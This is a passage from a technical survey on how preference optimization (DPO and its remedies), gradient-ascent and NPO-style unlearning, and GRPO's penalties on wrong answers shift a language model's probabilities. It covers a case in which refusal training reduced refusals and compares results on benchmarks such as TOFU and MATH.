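which is negative unless the model hasn't changed at all. For the model that moved from a 50:50 split between "yes" and "no" to 90:10, the average change is -0.51. Now suppose that supervised training has made the reference model write answers just like the preferred responses. Any later change, good or bad, must then lower the average log-likelihood of fresh responses of that kind. Real models match their training data only roughly, so this gives a tendency and not a guarantee.

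### When training to refuse reduces refusals

The strongest evidence of harm comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each of several hundred prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose the preferred answer.

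After one pass of DPO, the models refused much less often, even on the prompts they had trained on.

| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain this, because the data didn't reward compliance for its own sake.

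The models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Refusal rates probably dropped because DPO pushed one refusal up and a similar one down, much as it did with "No" and "Never", and the preferred refusals lost probability to harmful answers. Refusal rates also dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals.

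The researchers also tried pairs in which people had labelled one response as a refusal and the other as compliance. Preferred responses then became more likely, and the models didn't lose their refusals. This fits the explanation, but the learning rates also differed. For each dataset, the researchers chose the largest rate at which training was stable, which was 5 × 10^-6 for the models' own responses and 10^-6 for the human-labelled ones. The lower rate may account for part of the difference, and using a lower rate on the original pairs might have led to a smaller drop.

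The model wrote the pairs in this experiment just before training, so they were on-policy, at least in the looser sense. Fresh samples reduce squeezing, but they can make this problem worse, because a consistent model will often produce two responses of the same kind.

### When a fall is harmless

Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is usually harmful. They note that developers have successfully used DPO and similar methods to improve general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. Tajwar and colleagues' AlpacaFarm result also supports this.

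A stronger reply is that some preferred responses *should* become less likely, because "preferred" means only that a response beat one other response. The four answers discussed earlier have rewards of 2, 3, 4 and 7. If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.25 and β = 1, multiplying each probability by the exponential of the answer's reward and rescaling gives the ideal distribution for both reinforcement learning and DPO.

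| Reward | Probability before | Ideal probability | Change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.006 | -3.69 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.017 | -2.69 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.046 | -1.69 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.930 | +1.31 |

If the dataset pairs the answer that scored 4 with the one that scored 3, the first is the preferred response, yet perfect training lowers its log-likelihood by 1.69. This displacement improves the model because the probability moves to an answer that scored higher than both.

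The argument holds only if better answers exist and training finds them. DPO does not learn from that pair alone that the answer scoring 7 is good. The argument also fits some kinds of data poorly. Yuan and colleagues point out that when a much stronger model or a human expert wrote the preferred responses, developers usually want them to become more likely. Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics, because only a few responses are correct. They suggest that this is why DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests in several earlier papers.

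A falling log-likelihood of preferred answers is therefore a reason to check what the model now writes, but it is not enough on its own to tell whether training has gone wrong.

### Giving the preferred response more weight

Most remedies change the balance between the two pushes. In the general update from Tajwar and colleagues, the preferred gradient has weight c_1 and the dispreferred one c_2. The preferred response rises if

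c_1 / c_2 > (g_w · g_l) / ‖g_w‖²

and the dispreferred response falls if

c_1 / c_2 < ‖g_l‖² / (g_w · g_l)

as long as the dot product is positive. In the example with gradients of length 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the ratio has to lie between 1.2 and 3.33. DPO fixes it at 1, so the preferred response falls.

The simplest remedy is to add the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response, multiplied by a constant λ. This increases c_1 by λ and does not change c_2. Meta added such a term when it trained Llama 3 with DPO. λ is hard to choose because DPO's weight shrinks during training. With β = 0.1, that weight starts at 0.05, so λ = 0.1 gives a ratio c_1/c_2 of 3, which is inside the range in this example. Once the margin reaches 50, DPO's weight is 0.0007 and the ratio is about 150. The update is then almost pure supervised learning, which can also raise the probability of the dispreferred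 response.

DPO-Positive, the remedy that Pal and colleagues proposed, adds its extra push only when needed. As Yuan and colleagues write the loss, it is

-log σ( βm - λ max(0, log π_ref(y_w) - log π(y_w)) )

While the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, the second term is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. If its likelihood falls below that level, the ratio c_1/c_2 becomes 1 + λ/β. This protects the preferred response's starting likelihood without constantly training the model to imitate it. It also blocks the kind of fall that was useful in the example with four answers.

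Yuan and colleagues compared several losses on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, using Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. Under DPO, both the preferred and rejected responses tended to become less likely. Under DPO-Positive and three losses with a supervised term, the preferred response consistently became more likely. The remedies changed the likelihoods as expected from the condition, but this doesn't show that the summaries improved.

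In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals. They tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for this term and kept the one that gave the most refusals on the training prompts, so the result shows the method's best case in that experiment.

### Adjusting the balance during training

A fixed λ can't follow gradients that change from step to step. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, call the acceptable range for c_1/c_2 the disentanglement band and try to keep training in the middle of it. On a logarithmic scale, the middle is

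c_1 / c_2 = ‖g_l‖ / ‖g_w‖

which gives the two pushes equal strength. Yuan and colleagues had suggested the same ratio in 2024. In the example it is 2. If the two weights are changed by equal factors in opposite directions, the preferred log-likelihood rises by 0.57 where DPO lowered it by 0.2, and the dispreferred one still falls by 1.13.

As the two responses' gradients become more alike, a narrower range of weights will make the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. If the gradients pointed in exactly the same direction, no weights would do both. Reweighting therefore helps least with the most similar pairs.

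The method, called reward calibration, works with many existing losses. It estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer or the last trainable layers and averages them over recent steps. On Mistral-7B, it increased training time from about 11 hours to 11.4. In models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, it made training more likely to lower the probability of the dispreferred response without lowering that of the preferred one.

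Its effect on test scores was usually small. The table shows average scores across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Loss | Mistral-7B | With calibration | Qwen2.5-7B | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

The two large gains came from runs that had failed badly without calibration. The uncalibrated DPO and DDRO versions of Mistral-7B both scored 22.70% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, which is about chance level. Their scores on two other benchmarks were also identical to two decimal places. This looks more like model failure than a small drop in the likelihood of preferred answers. Oddly, the DPO model's score on grade-school mathematics was normal. Calibration evidently prevented these failures,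 but the other rows suggest that correcting the likelihoods adds little when training is already stable. Chen and colleagues reported a clearer benefit in open-ended writing, where a judge model gave Pythia-2.8B with calibrated DPO a win rate of 70.56%.

Another proposal accounts for how much the two responses differ in quality. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives an example in which both responses are good, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. DPO uses only the fact that one was preferred, so it penalises the other as it would a terrible response. Lan's method, MaPPO, reweights the dispreferred response using prior knowledge of the rewards. It improved results on three chat benchmarks across several model families. The method needs reward scores as well as preference labels, and any mistakes in them affect training.

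### Removing the pairs that cause it

Filtering changes the training data instead of the loss. Razin and colleagues ranked the refusal pairs by a length-corrected version of CHES and kept only the 5% with the lowest scores. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to score lower than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, so the filter mostly selected pairs that a person would consider informative. DPO on this subset increased refusals more than DPO on the full dataset with an added supervised term.

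The filtered run was also much shorter. The training set had about 370 pairs, so the 5% that were kept came to about 18, less than one batch of 32. If the filtered run also lasted one epoch, it made a single update, compared with about twelve on the full data. Less training may partly explain why refusals didn't fall, but it can't explain why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

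Discarding at least 85% of the data is expensive when people have labelled it, but matters little when a model can generate new pairs for free. Razin and colleagues did not test whether the filter improves general instruction following, where displacement is often harmless and pairs of similar responses may still contain useful information about which response is better.

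## Unlearning by gradient ascent: collapse and its remedies

A company may want a trained model to forget something, such as a private person's details or the text of a copyrighted novel. The texts to remove make up the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The surest method is to train a new model on the retain set alone, but for a large language model this costs too much to repeat for every deletion request. Researchers therefore use the retrained model as a standard for other unlearning methods, which should produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set.

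A model fails this standard if it still recites the private details. It also fails if it answers questions about that person with nonsense, because a model that had never read about the person would make a fluent guess.

### Why ascent does not retrace descent

Developers use gradient ascent to try to undo what the model learned from the forget set, but nothing in the loss marks the point where that learning began, so training continues past it. Updates are largest on improbable tokens, so the original learning slowed as it made the tokens more probable, whereas gradient ascent speeds up as it makes them less probable. The original training also balanced the forget set against everything else the model was learning, which gradient ascent alone does not do.

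Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace the damage to the factor of 1/p in the gradient, since ∇log p = (1/p)∇p. This factor grows without limit as p falls, but ∇p shrinks in proportion to p. For the token's own logit, ∇p is p(1 - p), so the product is 1 - p, which levels off near its maximum of 1 as p approaches 0. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed NPO, blame this nearly constant gradient for what they call catastrophic collapse, in which a model rapidly loses its general abilities and fluency.

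To counter the factor, Wang and colleagues multiply each token's log-likelihood by a weight of p^α. With α = 1, this is almost the same as unlikelihood for improbable tokens, because unlikelihood's weight is p/(1 - p). In their main experiments, they set α to 5 or 7. At α = 5, the weight is already 0.03 when p is 0.5, so the penalty mostly ends while the token is still quite likely. They compare the effect to stopping training early.

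### Linear and logarithmic drift

NPO's weight also fades, but according to how far a whole text's likelihood has fallen since the reference model. Zhang and colleagues proved how much this slows the drift in a simple setting, logistic regression with two classes. The probability of one class is the sigmoid of the dot product of an input and the parameters. There are n forget examples, no more than the number of parameters, and their inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that no two have a dot product larger than a constant divided by n. After t steps with learning rate η, the size of the change in the model's logits on the forget examples is

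- Gradient ascent: between two constant multiples of ηt/√n
- NPO: between two expressions of the form C√n log(1 + C′ηt/n), if η is at most 1.

The drift is linear in the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmic under NPO. A single, already improbable output shows why. Suppose that a step at full strength lowers its log-likelihood by 1, and let D be the total fall so far. Under gradient ascent, D = t. Under NPO, the likelihood ratio r is exp(-D), so the weight formula gives

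dD/dt = 2 / (1 + exp(βD))

which has the solution D + (exp(βD) - 1)/β = 2t. With β = 0.1, the two methods need the following numbers of steps.

| Fall in log-likelihood | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 | about 760 |
| 100 | 100 | about 110,000 |

NPO never stops pushing, but it soon becomes so slow that it might as well have stopped.

The theorem covers only the forget examples, but catastrophic collapse is mainly damage to everything else. Near-orthogonality also means that a step on one example barely affects another, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all texts. Zhang and colleagues tested for this damage separately in a small classifier, using 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. Under gradient ascent, predictions on the retain examples kept moving away from the retrained model's, even when the loss included ordinary training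 on those examples. Under NPO with the same training added, the predictions moved away slowly and then levelled off.

### A test with invented authors

Most evidence on language models comes from the *TOFU* benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. A model can learn about these authors only from fine-tuning on the profiles, so researchers know exactly where the information came from. They can also produce the retrained model with little compute, by fine-tuning again without some of the authors. The three tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

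The main measure of forgetting is based on a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a correct one, after adjusting for length. For example, one question asks for the genre of the author Carmen Montenegro. The evaluation compares a reworded correct answer (historical fiction) with five wrong ones in the same style (such as romance). A model that knows the answer tends to have a lower ratio than one that is guessing.

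A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the retrained model. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and returns a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the distributions were the same. This p-value is called the "forget quality", and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

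A high p-value shows only that the test found no clear difference, and the test can detect smaller differences as the number of questions grows. With the 40 questions of the 1% task, the p-value stays above 0.05 until the gap reaches about 0.3. With 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues used, a gap of about 0.11 fails. So the 10% task requires more forgetting and has a stricter test.

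The benchmark measures general ability by "model utility", the harmonic mean of nine scores. These come from applying three measures of answer quality to each of three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and world facts. Because the mean is harmonic, one score near zero pulls the whole figure down.

### A brief peak

Zhang and colleagues ran the three tasks on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs. On the 1% task, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step, after training on each question fewer than five times. Forget quality then fell sharply, even with ordinary training on the retain set added. On the larger tasks, gradient ascent's forget quality peaked below 0.05 and then dropped to almost nothing. Only NPO-based methods passed 0.05 on the 5% task. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss achieved meaningful forgetting while preserving most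 of the model's utility.

Past a certain point, more gradient ascent makes forgetting worse, because forgetting is judged by how closely the model resembles the retrained model. The retrained model still assigns some probability to the correct answers. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this length-adjusted probability was 0.15 for questions about the forgotten authors, compared with 0.99 before unlearning. Gradient ascent pushes the probability past this level and down to zero.

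A developer would have trouble stopping at the peak, because Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when it came, and outside a benchmark there is no retrained model to compare against. The timing of the peak may also explain why the two papers report different results. Maini and colleagues found that no baseline, including gradient ascent, passed 0.05 on the 1% task even after ten epochs, while Zhang and colleagues, who checked after every step and reported each method's best result, found some that did.

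### Gibberish, paraphrases and "I don't know"

After collapse, models often repeat a single word. Maini and colleagues trained a model for two epochs with gradient ascent and a KL penalty on the retain set, then asked it about an invented author's future plans. The answer began with a plausible phrase about a series of books and then repeated "running". In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with gradient ascent answered a question about the jobs of an author's parents by repeating "always". This answer scored zero on the usual measures of remaining knowledge, which counts as perfect forgetting.

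NPO more often leaves the fact in place and changes the wording. In another of their examples, the original model said that an author typically wrote in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it said that she mainly wrote in English. Li and colleagues sampled the original model's answers and tracked their likelihoods during unlearning. Under both methods, the most likely alternatives, which were also closest in meaning to the text being removed, gained probability at first. Their probability later collapsed along with everything else under gradient ascent, but not under NPO.

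Li and colleagues call this squeezing. In Ren and Sutherland's narrower sense, squeezing begins only later, because the memorised answer is initially the model's most probable output. The remedy is to penalise the model's most probable alternatives as well. On the 10% task with an 8-billion-parameter model, this slightly raised a combined score for forgetting and utility, from 0.63 with NPO to 0.64.

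Other methods avoid gibberish by training the model to give a specific replacement answer. One trains it to answer questions from the forget set with "I don't know", and another runs DPO with such a refusal as the preferred response. Zhang and colleagues found that these models also tended to answer commonsense questions with "I don't know". A retrained model would still answer those questions, though the extra refusals might be tolerable if the only aim were to keep a model from producing certain content. Refusal training may also leave the original answers recoverable. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to give replacement answers, the original ones were slightly easier to extract on the 1% task than before unlearning. By contrast, in the examples that Zhang and colleagues show of NPO with a retain loss, the model's answers are fluent but wrong about the forgotten authors, and correct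 about other things.

### Neighbouring facts and ordinary words

A model that remains fluent after unlearning may still have lost more knowledge than intended. Maini and colleagues found that the damage depends on how close a subject is to the forget set. When they used gradient ascent with a retain loss to forget 5% of the authors, answers about the retained authors got much worse, answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and answers about world facts hardly changed.

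NPO has the same problem, although the utility score partly hides it. In Fan and colleagues' runs on the 5% task, where the model must forget 10 of 200 authors, NPO with a retain loss lowered model utility only from 0.62 to 0.57. But the probability of correct answers about the 190 retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.51. Overall utility fell less because scores on real authors and world facts mostly held steady or rose.

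Wang and colleagues measured such side effects with the dot product between the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary loss on retained data. Under gradient ascent, the harm to retained data closely matched the effect on the forget set in size and timing. The harm and the intended effect were both smaller under NPO, and with β at 1 or 2 the harm was smaller than the intended effect.

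Part of the trouble is that a penalty on a whole text also penalizes its ordinary words, as He and Glass found with hostile sentences. A sentence that gives someone's birthplace, for example, contains one private fact and many ordinary words. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, use a language model to separate the unwanted words from the general ones. They either ask ChatGPT to mark the unwanted words, or hide each word in turn and have a smaller model, DistilBERT, guess it from the context. Words it guesses correctly count as general.

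In Zhou and colleagues' test on the 5% task, NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11. When they applied NPO only to the unwanted words, the model still lost 74% of its utility, and its loss on the general words rose even though they were not penalised. Zhou and colleagues therefore also train on the general words in the forget texts with the ordinary loss, and penalise the unwanted word's logit instead of its log-probability.

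The second change can avoid squeezing. In the earlier example, where tokens A to D had probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, a gradient-ascent step against D raised A to 0.683 and lowered B to 0.253. If D's logit falls by 1 and the others stay fixed, the probabilities become 0.604, 0.302, 0.091 and 0.004. A, B and C keep their proportions relative to each other, ignoring the effects of shared weights. However, lowering every logit by the same amount would also satisfy the new loss, without changing any probability.

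The full method did well on the invented authors. On the 10% task, forget quality stayed above 0.9 for Llama-2-7B-chat, and the model kept 70% of its utility. The method did less well on MUSE, a benchmark where a model has to forget much longer texts, either news articles or the Harry Potter books. Without a retain loss, its score for retained knowledge fell to zero on both tasks, as NPO's did, so sparing the ordinary words in a forget text evidently can't replace training on other text. With a retain loss, it retained far more on the Harry Potter task than NPO did (40.2 against 10.6), but less than SimNPO, a later variant of NPO (52.7).

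### Why a retain loss can improve forgetting

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss, which is meant to protect utility, on the 10% task while using NPO on the forget set. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 improved both utility and forget quality. Raising it from 2 to 5 improved utility further but reduced forget quality.

They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. The retain loss can preserve the form because answers about the retained authors have the same style and sentence patterns as answers about the forgotten ones. The model then writes a fluent answer with the wrong details, as the retrained model would. If the retain loss becomes too strong, it outweighs NPO and the facts stay. The conjecture fits the way forget quality is defined, since a model that has lost the form of an answer no longer resembles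 the retrained one.

The right retain weight depends on how much data the model must forget. With equal weights on the two losses, NPO scored above 0.05 when forgetting 20% or 30% of the data but only about 0.001 at 50%. Zhang and colleagues brought the score above 0.05 at 50% by raising the retain weight to 5, and at 90% by raising it to 12, with utility above 0.55 in both cases.

A retain loss does much less for gradient ascent, whose loss has no lower bound. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, adding a retain loss raised utility on the 5% task from 0 to 0.56, close to NPO's 0.57. Forget quality, however, was still only about 4 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.79 for NPO.

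The form of the retain loss also matters. Wang and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original ones, preserved those predictions better than ordinary training on the same text. All these results assume that a suitable retain set exists. The benchmark supplies one, but Maini and colleagues point out that finding such data would be difficult in practice.

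### NPO against later methods

Fan and colleagues argue that NPO depends too much on the reference model. Its weight starts at 1 for every text, however well the model has memorised it, so the early steps are close to gradient ascent and do much of the damage. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses the average log-likelihood per token:

L_SimNPO = -(2/β) log σ( -(β/|y|) log π(y) )

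where |y| is the number of tokens. If g is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the weight on the gradient is 2g^β/(1 + g^β), divided by |y|. With β = 2, the part before the division is 0.99 when g is 0.99 and 0.02 when g is 0.1. The penalty therefore fades when the text itself becomes improbable, as in unlikelihood training, and does so at the same typical token probability for short and long texts.

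On the 5% task, SimNPO's forget quality was 0.99, against 0.79 for NPO, with almost the same utility. NPO did worse on the shorter half of the answers (0.58) than on the longer half (0.81). Fan and colleagues conclude that NPO forgets short answers too little, but it may have forgotten them too much. A low forget quality doesn't show which of the two happened, and NPO's weight lets it lower the probabilities of tokens further in a short answer than in a long one.

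Later comparisons differ on which method is better. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each on the 10% task and scored them on forgetting, privacy and utility. The privacy score measures how hard it is to tell that the forget set was in the training data. RMU, which also appears in the table, scrambles the model's internal representations of unwanted text.

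| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

NPO ranks low because it forgot more than the retrained model did. This hurts its privacy score, since a suspiciously improbable answer reveals that someone tried to remove it. The combined score is a harmonic mean, so the poor privacy score dominates. Without privacy, NPO would score 0.68 and SimNPO 0.48. Including privacy probably explains why Li and colleagues, who combined only forgetting and utility, found the opposite order on the same task, with 0.58 to 0.63 for NPO and 0.29 to 0.47 for SimNPO across three model sizes. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes give very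 different results. They also tuned the methods without using the privacy scores, which may have favoured settings that cause too much forgetting.

NPO's original results have not always held in other settings. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, which used a KL penalty on retained text and five epochs, NPO's forget quality was far below 0.05 on the 5% and 10% tasks for both models tested. Applying NPO's weight to individual tokens instead of whole answers improved a measure of how easily the model could be led to complete a memorised answer. On the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, this measure fell from 0.076 to 0.016 for the forgotten authors and rose from 0.17 to 0.50 for the retained ones. Forget quality got worse, however, so whether the change is an improvement depends on the measure.

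Unlearning often suppresses knowledge without removing it. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge through methods such as light retraining and rephrased questions. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed paper, reports that SimNPO was among the methods most resistant to such retraining and that only a specially built baseline did as well.

Damage to neighbouring knowledge is still a problem for the newer methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares 12 methods on four models and three benchmarks. It measures how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the loss to the model's weights, separately for the forget set, for related material that the model should keep, and for unrelated text. In a test on hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, NPO and SimNPO both changed this sensitivity at least as much for the related material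 as for the forget set. Such changes inside the model do not necessarily make its answers worse, and a method's results could differ with another model or benchmark.

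## Penalising wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning penalises the model's own mistakes, which change as it learns, whereas unlearning penalises a fixed list of texts. The training tasks, such as maths problems with known results or coding tasks with tests, have answers that a program can check. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 or -1 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

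### How GRPO penalises a wrong answer

For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, often eight, and computes each answer's advantage from its reward r_i:

A_i = (r_i - group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and a fraction f of the answers are right. The advantage is then √((1 - f)/f) for each right answer and -√(f/(1 - f)) for each wrong one.

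| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | -0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | -1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | -2.65 |

A wrong answer gets the strongest penalty when the model usually gets the question right. If all eight sampled answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the update.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the correct steps of a wrong answer also get a negative gradient. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model asked to count the odd primes below 30. In one wrong answer, the model lists all the primes correctly but then leaves 29 out of the final set and answers 8 instead of 9, and GRPO penalises the correct list as much as the omission.

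### Training on mistakes alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested what the penalties contribute by training some models only on their right answers and others only on their wrong ones. The models trained on 7,500 competition problems from MATH, with eight sampled answers to each.

They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at any k, while one that has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each try scores 10% at k = 1 and 99.9% at k = 64. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and two smaller competition sets.

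| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
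| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With a single try, the model trained only by penalising wrong answers did almost as well as the one trained with GRPO. With 256 tries on MATH, it matched the model before reinforcement learning, while the model trained only by rewarding right answers scored 5.7 points lower. Penalising only wrong answers also kept the entropy of the model's predictions close to its original level. Rewarding only right answers reduced entropy quickly, and GRPO and PPO had intermediate effects.

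The MATH results are the strongest evidence, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The 6.6-point gap on AIME between the negative-only model and the untrained one at k = 256 amounts to two problems.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, can write out long reasoning in a "thinking" mode, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with this mode off. Penalties alone raised its single-try score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets with thinking on. Training on right answers alone didn't improve the model, and it significantly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. The penalties seem to have brought out an ability the model already had.

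Both models belong to the Qwen family, which is known for strong reasoning before any reinforcement learning, so penalties might achieve less in a model with fewer good alternatives. Performance also declined when Zhu and colleagues trained on mistakes alone for hundreds of steps, but not when they kept a tenth of the positive weight.

### Why penalties can be enough

The probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to one, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. Averaged over enough fresh samples, training only on right answers therefore produces the same update as training only on wrong ones, apart from details such as how the loss treats long answers. In REINFORCE with rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the two methods correspond to baselines of 0 and 1 respectively, and the baseline doesn't change the average on-policy update.

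The large differences in the table must therefore come from such details, from noise in small samples, or from taking several updates on each batch. Noise can have a lasting effect because each update changes what the model samples next. In the earlier example, two right answers have probability 0.3 each and a wrong one has probability 0.4. The table compares penalising the wrong answer with pushing up the probability of a right one, each in a single step of size 1.

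| | Right answer A | Right answer B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| After pushing A up | 0.552 | 0.203 | 0.245 |
| After pushing the wrong answer down | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.213 |

If answers A and B are both right and the model happens to sample A first, rewarding A makes B less likely. A is then more likely to be sampled and rewarded again. Penalising wrong answers doesn't favour either A or B. On questions that the model always answers correctly, training on right answers keeps adding this kind of noise, while training on wrong answers makes no updates.

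As explained earlier, penalties on fresh samples also cause little squeezing, because the freed probability spreads over other plausible tokens. Zhu and colleagues make this argument with a formula for the change in each logit. If the sampled wrong token k has probability p_k, the changes are proportional to

- -p_k (1 - p_k) for the token itself
- p_k p_j for any other token j.

Near-certain tokens, such as those required by grammar, therefore barely move.

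Compared with gradient ascent, the formula has an extra factor of p_k, which weakens penalties on rare tokens. This is correct on average over many samples, because rare tokens are seldom sampled. But the loss that Zhu and colleagues train with divides each token's probability by its value at the time of sampling, which cancels the factor for fresh samples. A rare token that is sampled in a wrong answer is therefore pushed down at nearly full strength, so individual steps can still squeeze.

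It's also unclear how far results from negative-only training apply to GRPO, which combines positive and negative updates. Wang and colleagues, who split DPO into its positive and negative parts, used the same probe on both kinds of training. When they trained a model only on penalties, in an unlearning task with the NPO loss, the penalties steadily moved it towards its final answers. In GRPO, as in PPO, the negative part opposed the positive part's movement towards the final answers.

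### Correct steps in wrong answers

Deng and colleagues studied how penalising wrong answers affects the right answers in the same group. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they started from the same model, took a single GRPO step, and measured the average change in the log-likelihood of the right answers. They tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

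For many questions, the right answers gained very little likelihood or lost some, which Deng and colleagues call lazy likelihood displacement. The term is broader than the displacement seen in DPO because it also covers small gains. When they removed the penalties, the gains were much larger, several times as large for many of the worst-affected questions. In one model, though, some right answers gained more with the penalties.

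The smallest changes occurred when a wrong answer was almost correct, or had the right result in the wrong format. The explanation extends the theory of Razin and colleagues from pairs of answers to groups. Penalising a token in a wrong answer does most to keep a right answer from becoming more likely when the model's hidden states and prediction errors are similar at that token and in the right answer. This often happens when the two answers share reasoning steps.

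The proposed remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), gives each token k in a wrong answer a score:

s_k = Σ_j α_jk (h_j · h_k)

The sum runs over all tokens j in the group's right answers, h is the hidden state from which the model predicts a token, and α measures how similar the prediction errors are. Training reduces the penalty on a token if its score exceeds a threshold based on how strongly the right answers support one another. In the example about primes, the high-scoring words included "prime", "odd" and "intersection", which belong to the correct part of the reasoning.

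In the single-step test, dropping the penalty on these tokens raised the likelihood of correct answers for every question. Dropping it on the same number of random tokens helped much less. The method therefore finds tokens that matter for displacement, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks after training on MATH.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
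|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The 3-billion-parameter model had the largest gain, which came mostly from the two smallest benchmarks. It solved one more AIME problem and five more AMC problems, but its average on the other three benchmarks fell by 1.2 points.

Deng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with no penalties. Average accuracy was 39.84%, 1.3 points below ordinary GRPO, even though removing penalties had generally led to larger likelihood gains for the sampled right answers. A small gain for those answers isn't necessarily a fault, because the probability may have gone to other right answers. Zhu and colleagues treat this restraint in reinforcing sampled answers as the strength of negative-only training. The single-step test can't show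 whether probability has gone to other right answers, because it tracks only the ones the model sampled.

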